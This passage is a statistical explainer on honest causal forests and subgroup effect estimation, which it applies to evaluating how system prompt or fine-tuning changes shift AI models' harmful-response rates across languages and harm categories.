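# Honest causal forests and double machine learning for estimating how a change to an AI system affects different groups of prompts

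## Subgroup effects of a change to an AI system

Causal forests and double machine learning are statistical methods for estimating the effect of an intervention, such as a drug, an advertisement or a government programme. A causal forest averages many decision trees, each of which separates units (patients, customers, prompts) that respond differently to the intervention. Double machine learning uses flexible prediction models to remove other influences on the outcome, then estimates the effect from what remains. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats every modification of a language model system as an intervention. The modification might be a round of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or a new system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation). The term *system change* covers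 both, and its effect is the outcome under the new version minus the outcome under the old one.

An average can hide effects that run in opposite directions. Suppose a system change cuts the rate of harmful responses by 10 percentage points on English prompts and raises it by 10 points on Hindi prompts. The overall rate stays the same on a test set with equal numbers of each. If 90% of the prompts are English, it falls by 8 points, and the system change looks like a success.

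Such reversals occur in practice. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned small open models on 1,000 harmless prompt-response pairs, translated so that each model trained in one of nine languages. They then counted how often the models complied with 440 harmful requests. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct complied more often with English requests whatever the fine-tuning language, but its compliance with requests in the fine-tuning language rose only for Hindi, English, Portuguese and Spanish. After fine-tuning in a language other than English, Gemma-3-4B-IT generally became safer in English and less safe in the fine-tuning language; in Portuguese, its compliance rate quadrupled.

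Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, reports that instructions alone had opposite effects in English and Japanese. In simulated groups of ten AI agents, giving alignment instructions to a larger share of the agents lowered an index of harmful group behaviour by 1.84 standard deviations in English and raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. The Japanese result is less certain. Its p-value was 0.038, and when Fukui repeated the test on three model families, only the English result held for all of them.

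How much this variation matters depends on the decision. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes effects that differ in size from effects that differ in sign. If a developer will ship any change that reduces harm, only a difference in sign is a reason not to ship it for all prompts. If the change also has a drawback, such as more refusals of legitimate requests, a difference in size can affect the decision too.

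It is harder to tell which differences between groups are real. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on an update to ChatGPT, lists the share of responses free of disallowed content in eight categories. Between the previous model and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share rose from 98.7% to 99.7% for nonviolent illicit behaviour. It fell from 94.3% to 90.6% for extremism, from 97.0% to 91.4% for sexual content and from 82.7% to 76.5% for gore. OpenAI found the falls for sexual content and gore statistically significant, but not the 3.7-point fall for extremism.

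### A running example

Developers commonly add safety instructions to a chat model's system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. In an invented example, a developer adds one such instruction, and an evaluator samples 2,000 harmful requests in 20 groups of 100, one group for each combination of four languages (English, Spanish, Hindi, Japanese) and five harm categories (weapons, fraud, hate, self-harm, hacking). The model answers each request once with the instruction and once without it. A human or model judge scores each response 1 if it complies with the request and 0 if it does not.

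In every group the rate of harmful responses falls from 10% to 5%. The pairs of responses divide as follows:

| | New version safe | New version harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version safe** | 88% | 2% | 90% |
| **Old version harmful** | 7% | 3% | 10% |
| **Total** | 95% | 5% | 100% |

7% of prompts change from harmful to safe and 2% change from safe to harmful, so the harmful share falls by 5 percentage points. These are the true rates in the population of prompts, and they are the same in all 20 groups. Any difference between the groups in a sample is therefore noise.

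### Average, conditional and subgroup effects

The standard notation gives each prompt $i$ two *potential outcomes*: $Y_i(1)$, the score it would get under the new version, and $Y_i(0)$, the score under the old one. The *average effect* is the mean difference over the whole target population of prompts:

$$\tau = E[Y(1) - Y(0)].$$

In the running example $\tau = 0.05 - 0.10 = -0.05$.

Let $X_i$ stand for the recorded features of a prompt, such as its language, its harm category and its length. The *conditional effect*, often abbreviated CATE for conditional average treatment effect, is the mean difference among prompts that share the feature values $x$:

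$$\tau(x) = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x].$$

The *subgroup effect* is the mean difference over a defined group $G$, for instance all Hindi prompts about weapons:

$$\tau_G = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X \in G] = E[\tau(X) \mid X \in G].$$

The second equality expresses a subgroup effect as an average of conditional effects, weighted by how common each kind of prompt is within the group. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) derives it this way, using the example of a training programme's effect on people aged 18 to 30. Bi and colleagues point out that all three quantities share one formula and differ only in how much information they condition on, and that conditioning on more information makes the effect harder to estimate.

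If language and harm category are the only features, the conditional effect at "Hindi, weapons" equals the subgroup effect for Hindi weapons prompts. The two can differ if the features also record whether a prompt presents its request as fiction. Suppose half the Hindi weapons prompts are plain requests, on which the instruction lowers the harmful rate by 10 points, and half present the request as fiction, on which it has no effect. The conditional effects are then a fall of 10 points and zero, while the subgroup effect is their average, a fall of 5 points.

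The effect on a single prompt also differs from the conditional effect, which is an average over prompts with the same recorded features. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects"*, gives an example in which each unit's effect is $1 + x + z$, where the analyst records $x$ but not $z$. When $x$ and $z$ have a particular negative correlation, the conditional effect equals 1 at every value of $x$, but the effect on more than a third of individual units is negative. A causal forest that estimated the conditional effect perfectly would not reveal these negative effects. Vegetabile also shows that the conditional effects in one experiment depend on which features the analyst conditions on, and that different choices can produce patterns that appear to contradict each other.

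In most fields, nobody can observe a treatment's effect on a single unit because, as *Machine Learning Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2018) notes, each person either receives the treatment or does not. With prompts, both versions of an AI system can answer the same prompt many times. One response from each version is not enough to measure the effect on that prompt, since a language model may answer differently on each attempt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this variation *prediction noise*, and calls the variation from sampling one set of questions rather than another *data noise*.

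Prediction noise alone could explain the 2% of prompts in the example that went from safe to harmful. Suppose one prompt in six is risky, with a 60% chance of a harmful response under the old version and a 30% chance under the new one, and the remaining prompts never draw a harmful response. With one independent response per version, the expected share that changes from safe to harmful is $\tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.4 \times 0.3 = 2\%$, and the share that changes from harmful to safe is $\tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.6 \times 0.7 = 7\%$. These shares match the table, even though the instruction made no prompt more likely to draw a harmful response. The same table could also come from a population in which the instruction does make harmful responses more likely on some prompts. Only repeated responses to the same prompts could distinguish these cases.

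### When a comparison measures an effect

In the running example, both versions answer every prompt, so neither can get an easier set. Logs from a deployed system usually hold only one response per prompt, from whichever version handled it. Let $W_i = 1$ if the new version answered prompt $i$ and $W_i = 0$ if the old one did. A comparison based on such logs depends on several conditions.

*Consistency* means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome under the version named in the log, so $Y_i = Y_i(W_i)$. It fails if, for example, a server used a cached copy of the old system prompt to produce responses logged under the new version.

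*Randomisation* means that chance alone decides which version answers, as when the evaluator flips a coin for each prompt. The *propensity*, $e(x) = P(W = 1 \mid X = x)$, is the probability that a prompt with features $x$ goes to the new version. With a fair coin, it is 0.5 for every prompt.

*No unmeasured confounding* means that among prompts with the same recorded features, the choice of version is unrelated to the potential outcomes. Randomisation ensures this. Without it, the raw comparison can have the wrong sign, as Frauen and colleagues illustrate with a router that makes a larger model look worse by sending it harder queries. The running example's average harmful rates of 10% under the old version and 5% under the new would arise if half the prompts were hard, with rates of 18% and 9%, and half were easy, with rates of 2% and 1%. If a router sent 90% of the hard prompts and 10% of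 the easy ones to the new version, the logs would show a harmful rate of 8.2% for the new version and 3.6% for the old. A change that halves the rate on both kinds of prompt would then appear to more than double it. Comparing hard prompts with hard and easy with easy recovers the true average fall of 5 points, but this requires logs that record difficulty, and collecting more logs without it would not remove the bias.

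*Overlap* means that every kind of prompt has some chance of going to either version. If the router sent every Hindi weapons prompt to the new version, there would be no responses from the old version to compare with. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (Wager and Athey, 2017), which introduced causal forests, requires the propensity to stay a fixed distance from both 0 and 1. Overlap deserves more attention in subgroup work than when only the average matters, because it can be adequate in the full sample and still fail inside a subgroup, as Bi and colleagues warn.

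### How precisely the example measures the effect

The *standard error* of an estimate measures how much it would typically vary if the evaluator drew a new sample of prompts of the same size and ran the evaluation again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing it from the differences between the two versions on each prompt. Write $D_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$ for those differences. For $n$ independently drawn prompts,

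$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(D)/n}.$$

In the running example, $D$ is $-1$ for 7% of prompts, $+1$ for 2% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is $0.07 + 0.02 - 0.05^2 = 0.0875$. The standard error of its mean over 2,000 prompts is $\sqrt{0.0875/2000} = 0.0066$, or about 0.7 percentage points. For one group of 100 prompts, the same calculation gives 0.0296, or about 3 points.

A 95% *confidence interval* is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Its *coverage* is the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value. If an evaluator ran the example a thousand times on fresh prompts, about 950 of the overall intervals should contain the true fall of 5 points. For a sample that happens to match the true rates exactly, the intervals are:

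| Prompts compared | Number | Estimated effect (points) | Standard error (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 2,000 | −5 | 0.7 | −6.3 to −3.7 |
| One language | 500 | −5 | 1.3 | −7.6 to −2.4 |
| One language and harm category | 100 | −5 | 3.0 | −10.8 to +0.8 |

The same 5-point fall is clear overall but uncertain in the group of 100, because only nine prompts there change. Seven improve and two get worse. If the instruction had no average effect in that group, improvements and deteriorations would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as seven to two would still occur about 18% of the time.

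Pairing has already reduced the standard errors in this example. If the two versions had answered separate samples of 2,000 prompts each, the standard error would have been 0.8 points overall and 3.7 in a group. Miller calls this gain free because it arises from two models tending to do well or badly on the same questions. Adding prompts reduces the standard error further, but slowly. For an 80% chance that a group's interval excludes zero, the evaluator would need about 275 prompts in that group, or 5,500 across all 20 groups. Extra responses to the same prompts reduce prediction noise but not data noise. In the version of the example where one prompt in six is risky, collecting ten responses to each prompt from each version would cut a group's standard error from 3 points to 1.4, which would help an evaluator who can't easily write more Hindi weapons prompts.

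All of this assumes that the evaluator fixed the groups in advance and that both versions answered every prompt. Causal forests and double machine learning are meant for cases where one or both of these assumptions fail. Causal forests address the error that comes from searching for groups. If the true fall is 5 points in each of the 20 groups and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points, the most improved group would show a fall of around 10 points on average and the least improved almost none. An evaluator who picks out groups because their effects look extreme will therefore exaggerate those effects. Double machine learning addresses the error that comes from adjusting for which prompts went to which version. When an evaluator relies on flexible models for this adjustment, the models' errors can carry over into the estimated effect, and the confidence interval may then be narrow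 and centred on the wrong value.

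## Honest splitting in causal trees and forests

A causal tree sorts prompts into groups using a series of yes/no questions about their features, such as whether a prompt is in Hindi or concerns weapons. The final groups are the tree's *leaves*. Each question separates prompts on which the system change has different effects, whereas the questions in an ordinary decision tree separate prompts with high harmful rates from prompts with low ones. Athey and Imbens introduced the method in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2015) so that researchers could discover subgroups in an experiment's data and still report valid confidence intervals for them. A causal forest averages many such trees.

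### How a causal tree grows

The algorithm starts with all prompts in one group and tries every available question. Each question divides the group into two child groups, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ prompts and estimated effects $\hat\tau_1$ and $\hat\tau_2$. The algorithm keeps the question with the highest score

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{(n_1+n_2)^2}\,(\hat\tau_1-\hat\tau_2)^2$$

and repeats the search inside each child group until the groups reach a minimum size. The squared difference rewards questions whose child groups show different effects, and the fraction in front favours child groups of similar size. Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2016), in *Generalized Random Forests*, use the same score for a much wider family of estimates.

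The score estimates how much a split would improve the tree's predictions. A tree predicts the same effect for every prompt in a group, namely the group's average, so its squared error is the variance of the conditional effects within the group. If a group with average effect $\tau_0$ divides into shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average effects $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, this error falls by

$$p_1\tau_1^2+p_2\tau_2^2-\tau_0^2 = p_1p_2(\tau_1-\tau_2)^2.$$

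Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025) prove in *Honesty in Causal Forests* that, for any fixed split, the score converges to this reduction as the number of prompts grows.

In a small sample, noise also affects the score. Suppose the evaluator in the running example grows a tree on half of the prompts, which is 1,000 prompts. By chance, the estimated effect might be −8 points on the 250 Hindi prompts and −4 on the other 750, for a score of 0.1875 × 16 = 3.0. In the same sample, it might be −9 on the 200 weapons prompts and −4 on the other 800, for a score of 0.16 × 25 = 4.0. The algorithm would then split on weapons, even though the true effect is −5 in every group.

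Since the score is never negative, the algorithm needs a reason to stop. Athey and Imbens build one into the criterion by subtracting a penalty for noisy leaves. For data in which each prompt goes to one version at random, their algorithm looks for the partition that maximises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \hat\tau^2(X_i)\;-\;\frac{2}{N}\sum_{\ell}\left(\frac{S_1^2(\ell)}{p}+\frac{S_0^2(\ell)}{1-p}\right).$$

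Here $N$ is the number of prompts used to grow the tree, with an equal number held back for estimation, and $p$ is the share of prompts that go to the new version. In leaf $\ell$, $S_1^2(\ell)$ and $S_0^2(\ell)$ are the variances of the scores under the new and old versions. The first term grows when the leaves show different effects, and the second grows with every additional leaf.

When both versions answer every prompt, the variance of the paired differences replaces the expression in brackets. In the running example that variance is 0.0875, or 875 in squared percentage points, so each extra leaf adds a penalty of 2 × 875 / 1,000 = 1.75. The spurious weapons split gains 4.0, which exceeds the penalty, so the tree keeps it. If a coin flip had sent each prompt to only one version, the penalty would be 5.5, and the same estimated difference would not justify a split.

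The penalty is right for a single partition that the evaluator fixes in advance, but too small for a partition chosen as the best of many. With nine possible first questions (one for each language and harm category) and no true differences, the apparent gain from at least one question would exceed the penalty in roughly three samples out of four. Athey and Imbens acknowledge that the criterion overstates the fit of a tree as it grows deeper, so they prune the tree by cross-validation, which checks the partition against prompts not used to grow it.

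### From one tree to a forest

Once the tree is complete, the effect in a leaf is the mean score under the new version minus the mean score under the old one:

$$\hat\tau(\ell)=\frac{1}{n_\ell^1}\sum_{i\in\ell,\,W_i=1}Y_i-\frac{1}{n_\ell^0}\sum_{i\in\ell,\,W_i=0}Y_i,$$

where $n_\ell^1$ and $n_\ell^0$ count the leaf's responses from each version. In the running example this equals the average paired difference among the leaf's prompts.

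A single tree gives an evaluator a short list of groups with one estimate each, which is easy to report. But a slightly different sample can produce a different tree, and the estimates jump at the boundaries between leaves. Wager and Athey reduce both problems by averaging many trees, each of which they grow as follows:

1. Draw a random subsample of the data without replacement and divide it into a splitting half and an estimation half.
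2. Choose the splits using outcomes from the splitting half only. Each leaf must keep a minimum number of estimation-half responses from each version.
3. Estimate the effect in each leaf from the estimation half.

To predict the effect for a prompt with features $x$, the forest averages the estimates from the leaves that contain $x$. Wager and Athey also require the choice of feature at each split to be partly random, so that every feature has a chance of being used and the leaves become narrow in all directions.

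A forest can also be understood as a way of deciding which prompts are similar. In the formulation of Athey and colleagues, prompt $i$ receives the weight

$$\alpha_i(x)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b\,:\,i\in L_b(x)}\frac{1}{|L_b(x)|},$$

where $B$ is the number of trees and $L_b(x)$ is the set of prompts in the same leaf as $x$ in tree $b$. The sum includes only the trees in which prompt $i$ shares a leaf with $x$. If the effect varies mainly by language, then Hindi prompts about fraud will often share a leaf with a Hindi prompt about weapons and will count heavily towards its estimate. English prompts about weapons will count for little. The forest works this out from the data, whereas older matching methods rely on a measure of distance that the analyst picks beforehand.

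### What "honest" means

Athey and Imbens call a model honest if it uses different information to select its structure, such as the groups in a tree, and to estimate effects given that structure. In Wager and Athey's version, an honest tree can use each individual outcome to place the splits or to estimate the effects within leaves, but not both. *Adaptive* estimation uses the same outcomes for both purposes. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (2025) reports that most earlier methods of subgroup search were adaptive and relied on pruning, resampling or statistical tests to keep the results stable.

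Splitting the sample is the usual way to make a tree honest, but Wager and Athey also describe *propensity trees*, which place splits by predicting which version answered each prompt and save all the outcomes for estimation. These trees suit logs from a router that sends different kinds of prompt to different versions. They don't help find differences in effects when versions are assigned at random, because the assignments then contain no pattern to predict.

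"Honest" has two other meanings. Statisticians call a *confidence interval* honest if its coverage is at least the stated level for every distribution in some broad class. Honest splitting does not ensure this. An AI model is called honest if it does not try to deceive, which is unrelated to honest splitting.

### The bias that honest splitting removes

Picking out the most and least favourable of the 20 groups in the running example exaggerates both results. On average, the highest and lowest of 20 normally distributed estimates lie 1.87 standard errors above and below the true value. With a true effect of −5 points in both groups and a standard error of 3 points, their estimates should be about +0.5 and −10.5 points.

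The confidence intervals are also unreliable. The interval for the most favourable group misses the true effect whenever the group's estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors too favourable. The chance that none of the 20 groups has such an error is $0.975^{20}$, so the nominal 95% interval has a real coverage of about 60%.

We can solve this problem by using one half of the data to identify the most favourable group and the other half to estimate its effect, because the errors in the second half are then unrelated to the choice of group. However, this leaves each group with 50 prompts for estimation instead of 100, which raises its standard error from 3.0 to 4.2 points.

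| | Same prompts choose and estimate | Half choose, half estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected estimate, most favourable group | −10.5 | −5 |
| Expected estimate, least favourable group | +0.5 | −5 |
| Standard error of a group's estimate | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Coverage of the 95% interval for the most favourable group | about 60% | about 95% |

The last figure is approximate, since only four or five prompts would change in a typical group of 50.

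An adaptive tree has the same problem, though it is harder to see. Athey and Imbens explain that its splits tend to group prompts with extreme outcomes, so the averages in its leaves are more extreme than they would be in new data. They measured the consequences in simulations with 2, 10 and 20 features and 500 or 1,000 observations in each half. Across these designs, the 90% intervals contained the true leaf effect 80% to 85% of the time with adaptive causal trees and 89% or 90% of the time with honest trees.

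In the same simulations, honest splitting made predictions of effects less accurate. Athey and Imbens compared an honest tree that divided 1,000 observations into two halves with an adaptive tree that used all 1,000 both to choose splits and to estimate effects. The adaptive tree's squared error in predicting effects was between 7% and 24% lower.

### The bias that honest splitting adds

Hou and Fernández-Loría explain this cost by separating two kinds of error in a tree's prediction for a prompt. *Approximation error* is the difference between the average effect in the prompt's leaf and the conditional effect for that kind of prompt. *Estimation error* is the difference between the estimated leaf average and the true one. Honest splitting removes the bias in estimation error, but it leaves less data for choosing the splits, so the tree more often misses the features that matter and the bias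 from approximation grows.

Hou and Fernández-Loría illustrate this with a tree that makes a single split. One yes/no feature determines whether the effect is above or below average, and the other features are irrelevant. An honest tree gives an unbiased estimate when it splits on the right feature and predicts the overall average for everybody when it splits on a wrong one. An adaptive tree finds the right feature more often, because it uses twice as much data to choose the split. But when it does, it exaggerates the effect, because the right feature is easier to find in samples that happen to overstate the effect. They prove that in this setting the exaggeration never outweighs the gain from finding the right feature more often. The adaptive tree's prediction is still too close to the average, but less so than the honest tree's.

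In the earlier example of Hindi weapons prompts, the instruction had an effect of −10 points on plain requests and zero on requests presented as fiction. Suppose an evaluator has 200 of these prompts and records ten yes/no features, each of which divides the prompts evenly, and only the fiction feature matters. With as much noise per prompt as in the running example, an adaptive tree splits on the fiction feature about 69% of the time. An honest tree, which uses 100 of the prompts to choose its split, does so about 45% of the time. For a plain request, where the true effect is −10, the honest tree's average prediction is −7.3. The adaptive tree's prediction averages −10.9 when it splits on the fiction feature and −5 when it doesn't, or −9.1 overall.

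Honesty removes bias only from the leaf averages, and the tree may still split the prompts into the wrong groups.

### Why a forest of honest trees is not itself honest

Wager and Athey point out that honest splitting doesn't waste half of the data in a forest, because the forest divides the data again for every tree. If a forest has 2,000 trees and each one uses a random half of the prompts, a typical prompt helps to place the splits in about 500 trees and to estimate effects in about 500 others, so the forest uses every outcome for both purposes.

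Hou and Fernández-Loría consider this another leak. The estimation errors are independent of the choice of leaves within each tree but not across trees, because the outcomes that shaped one tree's leaves are used in another tree's estimates. Hou and Fernández-Loría reserve the term *forest honesty* for the stricter condition that the estimation errors in each tree are unrelated to the leaves of all the trees, and they note that honest causal forests only approximate it.

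The leak affects the forest's variance but does not bring back the bias in the leaf estimates, since an average of unbiased estimates is unbiased. The variance of a forest with many trees depends on how strongly the trees' predictions are correlated, and Hou and Fernández-Loría trace this correlation to several causes. The trees tend to find or miss an informative split in the same samples, and they reuse the same outcomes when estimating effects. Errors that influence one tree's leaves also reappear in another tree's estimates, and full forest honesty would eliminate this last cause.

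An evaluator could obtain forest honesty by dividing the data once, before growing any trees, and drawing every tree's splitting half from one part and its estimation half from the other. *Geodesic Causal Forests* (2026) takes this approach. Hou and Fernández-Loría advise against it when the aim is accurate prediction, because they expect it to make the trees more alike and their average noisier.

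The distinction matters most when an evaluator searches the predictions of a finished, ordinary honest forest for the group with the largest predicted effect. Every outcome has already contributed to those predictions, so the honesty of the individual trees doesn't protect against selection bias from this search. The evaluator would need to estimate the group's effect on prompts that no tree has used.

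### What the benchmarks show

To find out how much these trade-offs matter, Hou and Fernández-Loría compared honest and adaptive forests on 7,500 datasets from a 2016 competition for causal estimators. Each dataset has 4,802 observations and 58 features, and combines real records from an infant health programme with outcomes simulated so that the true conditional effects are known. The researchers reassigned the treatment at random, trained both forests on 4,000 observations and tuned the leaf size of each separately. They excluded the 496 datasets in which neither forest detected any variation in effects, leaving 7,004.

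The adaptive forest was more accurate than the honest forest in 75% of cases. Hou and Fernández-Loría score each forest by the share of the variation in true effects that it captures. Compared with always picking the better forest in hindsight, using the adaptive forest everywhere lost an average of 1.4 percentage points of that share, and using the honest forest everywhere lost 3.4. The adaptive forest was the wrong choice less often, but when it was, it lost an average of 5.4 points, compared with 4.6 for the honest forest. Its losses rose sharply in the worst 2% of cases.

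The result depended on the signal-to-noise ratio, here the variance of the conditional effects divided by the variance of the random noise in outcomes. In the tenth of datasets with the weakest signal, the honest forest did better and needed about 7% less data to match the adaptive forest. As the signal strengthened, the honest forest came to need up to 27% more. That 27% is a share of the full 4,000 observations, so an adaptive forest with roughly 2,900 observations still beat an honest forest with 4,000. Relative to the smaller sample, the honest forest needed over a third more data.

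The estimated biases and variances fit the explanation. Adaptive forests had lower bias and honest forests had lower variance at every signal level. Estimation bias, the problem honest splitting is meant to solve, was small even in the adaptive forests. It also reduced their overall bias, because it tended to have the opposite sign to the approximation bias.

It is unclear how far this carries over to AI evaluations, because the benchmark outcomes are simulated and come from a medical setting, while a judge's verdicts on responses are often yes or no, with few yeses. A second test by Hou and Fernández-Loría is closer to an AI evaluation. It uses a synthetic dataset of 600,000 telecom customers, in which an offer raises the rate of a yes/no outcome by 4.95 percentage points on average, almost exactly the size of the effect in the running example. The adaptive forest predicted clearly better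 on larger training samples, though its lead narrowed from about 50,000 customers upwards. With 2,000 customers or fewer, the honest forest was slightly better, but both forests predicted worse than assigning the average effect to everyone.

That last result matters for an evaluator with 2,000 prompts. Pairing helps, because each prompt in the running example gets a response from both versions, while each customer either received the offer or did not. Even so, if the effects vary little, choosing between an honest and an adaptive forest may matter less than deciding whether to use a forest at all. Hou and Fernández-Loría conclude the same about weak signals. In the running example the signal is zero, so the overall average is the best prediction for every prompt.

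### Whether honesty should be the default

The two most widely used software packages for causal forests, grf and EconML, apply honest splitting by default. Many users seem to accept this without much thought. Hou and Fernández-Loría found 45 papers using causal trees or forests in management and operations research journals. Of these, 22 reported using honest estimation, 14 gave a reason for it, and two considered whether it might reduce accuracy.

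Brantner, Zhao and colleagues (2023) also questioned using honest splitting by default in *Comparison of Methods That Combine Multiple Randomized Trials*. They found no consensus on when to use it and left it out of their main simulations, partly because it requires large samples and partly because Dandl and colleagues had found adaptive forests more accurate in a setting that resembled a randomised trial.

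The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Wager and Athey report that honest trees can reduce prediction error in practice as well as bias. They also present evidence that adaptive forests with very small leaves can fit outliers so closely that their predictions near the edges of the data stay wrong however large the sample becomes. The forests in the benchmark had tuned leaf sizes, which limits this problem, so an evaluator who runs an adaptive forest without tuning should not expect the same results.

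For predictions about individual prompts, honesty is best treated as a setting to test. A developer might want such predictions to route each prompt to whichever version is less likely to respond harmfully. The total error across all prompts is what matters for this use, and some exaggeration is tolerable if the forest finds more of the real differences. Hou and Fernández-Loría suggest starting with the honest forest and switching to the adaptive one only if its error on held-out data is lower by at least one standard error. This rule lost 1.2 points on average in the benchmark, less than either forest alone.

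Reporting the effect on a particular group is a different task. In the running example, if the evaluator named the group in advance, the typical error is 3.0 points using all 100 prompts and 4.2 using half of them, so splitting the sample only makes the estimate less accurate. If the group was chosen because it looked best among the 20, using all the prompts gives a typical error of 5.7 points, nearly all of it exaggeration, compared with 4.2 using fresh prompts. Honest splitting then improves accuracy as well as coverage. Safety reports that highlight the prompts on which a system change works best, or backfires worst, nearly always describe groups chosen from the results in this way.

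Hou and Fernández-Loría accept that the case for honesty is stronger when the goal is a confidence interval or a hypothesis test. They propose using an honest forest for intervals and tests and a separate adaptive forest for individual predictions. This division seems right for AI evaluations too, as long as the evaluator does not attach the honest forest's intervals to the adaptive forest's estimates.

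Honest intervals from a single tree can still be too wide to support many conclusions. With 50 estimation prompts in each of the 20 groups, a typical 95% interval would run from −13.2 to +3.2 points, and restoring the original standard error of 3 points would take 4,000 prompts instead of 2,000. A tree with fewer leaves loses less precision. If the evaluator's tree had stopped after the spurious split on weapons, the estimation half would contain 200 weapons prompts and 800 others, with standard errors of 2.1 and 1.0 points. Both estimates would be close to −5, and the evaluator would see that most of the apparent difference had disappeared.

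These intervals also describe the average effect in a leaf, which can hide different conditional effects, as it would if a leaf held both the plain and the fictional Hindi weapons requests. A forest estimates the conditional effect itself, so its intervals must also account for approximation error. Wager and Athey prove that under certain conditions this error becomes negligible as the sample grows. In a sample of fixed size, it can be the larger part of the total error, and *Significance-First Splitting* (2026) points out that the standard variance estimate for forests does not include it.

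## Accuracy on average and accuracy for a particular kind of prompt

Wager and Athey's proof that approximation error becomes negligible in large samples relies on several conditions, including one that prevents trees from splitting off very small groups. Without that condition, a single tree can be accurate for most prompts but badly wrong for a few.

### The conditions of Wager and Athey's theorem

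The theorem concerns the conditional effect at one point $x$, a combination of feature values that the evaluator fixes in advance. It assumes that the prompts are independent draws from one population and that their $d$ features are continuous, with no combination of values too rare. The scores must be noisy but free of extreme outliers, which is automatic for yes/no scores. The other conditions are:

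- *No unmeasured confounding, overlap and honesty.* These have the meanings given earlier.
- *Smooth effects.* The expected score under each version changes gradually with the features. A small step in the features can change it by at most a constant times the length of the step.
- *Random choice of features.* At every split, each feature has a probability of at least $\pi/d$ of being the one the tree splits on, where $\pi$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
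- *Balanced splits.* Every split leaves at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the group on each side, for some fixed $\alpha$ up to 0.2. The tree keeps splitting until its leaves hold only a few responses from at least one of the versions.
- *Subsample size.* Each tree uses a random subsample of $s$ prompts, and $s$ grows in proportion to $n^\beta$, where $\beta$ is below 1 but above a minimum that depends on $d$, $\pi$ and $\alpha$.

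Under these conditions,

$$\frac{\hat\tau(x)-\tau(x)}{\sigma_n(x)} \;\to\; N(0,1), \qquad \sigma_n(x)\to 0.$$

As the sample grows, the distribution of the forest's error divided by its standard error $\sigma_n(x)$ approaches a normal distribution centred on zero. Statisticians call this *asymptotic normality* at a point. Wager and Athey also show how to estimate the standard error from the forest by measuring how much the trees' predictions depend on whether each prompt was in their subsample. The coverage of the usual 95% interval then approaches 95%.

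In a paired design, both versions answer every prompt, so the expected value of the difference $D_i$ at $x$ is the conditional effect $\tau(x)$. The evaluator can then grow an ordinary regression forest on the differences. Wager and Athey prove the same result for regression forests, without any condition on confounding or overlap.

Most of the remaining conditions make the leaves narrow, because approximation error is the only source of bias in an honest tree. If effects are smooth, this bias is at most proportional to the leaf's width. Balanced splits and the random choice of features ensure the leaf shrinks in every direction as the subsample grows.

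### How slow the guaranteed convergence can be

A larger subsample allows deeper trees with narrower leaves, which reduces bias. But the subsamples then overlap more, so the trees resemble each other and averaging them removes less noise. Wager and Athey's minimum for $\beta$ is the value above which they can prove that bias shrinks faster than noise:

$$\beta_{\min} = 1-\left(1+\frac{d}{\pi}\,\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\log(1/(1-\alpha))}\right)^{-1}.$$

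Their proof also shows that, apart from logarithmic factors, the forest's variance shrinks no faster than $n^{\beta-1}$. The standard error is the square root of this, so it shrinks no faster than $n^{-(1-\beta)/2}$. The most favourable values that the theorem allows are $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\pi = 1$, which give:

| | Group fixed in advance | Forest, 2 features | Forest, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
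| Minimum $\beta$ | – | 0.935 | 0.986 |
| Standard error shrinks like | $n^{-0.5}$ | $n^{-0.032}$ | $n^{-0.007}$ |
| Increase in prompts needed to halve it | 4 times | 2 billion times | $10^{44}$ times |

Real forests do much better than this, because the proof combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. It counts the fewest splits that could lead to a leaf, which assumes that every split keeps only 20% of the prompts. It then assumes that each of these splits narrows the leaf by only about 20%, as if the split had kept 80% of the prompts. Wager and Athey suggest that a smaller subsample might be enough when only a few features matter. The table therefore shows how little the theorem guarantees and is not a forecast of a real forest's accuracy.

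The theorem also provides no error bound for any particular number of prompts. It restricts how the subsample size grows with the number of prompts, a condition no one can check at a single sample size. An evaluator with 2,000 prompts could use subsamples of 200 or 1,000, and either choice could belong to a sequence that satisfies this condition.

In one of Wager and Athey's simulations, with 2,000 observations and eight features, the 95% intervals contained the true effect 12% of the time when each tree used 200 observations and 91% of the time when each used 1,000. In another, with 10,000 observations and an effect that rose steeply towards one corner of the feature space, coverage fell from 94% with two features to 73% with eight. The forest's average squared error barely changed, and with eight features it was about a tenth of a standard matching method's. Wager and Athey attribute the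 lower coverage mainly to bias, because the forest flattened the peak in the corner.

The guarantee also applies to only one point at a time. If an evaluator computes an interval for each of 2,000 prompts and reports the most alarming one, the theorem does not guarantee that this interval is valid.

### What happens without balanced splits

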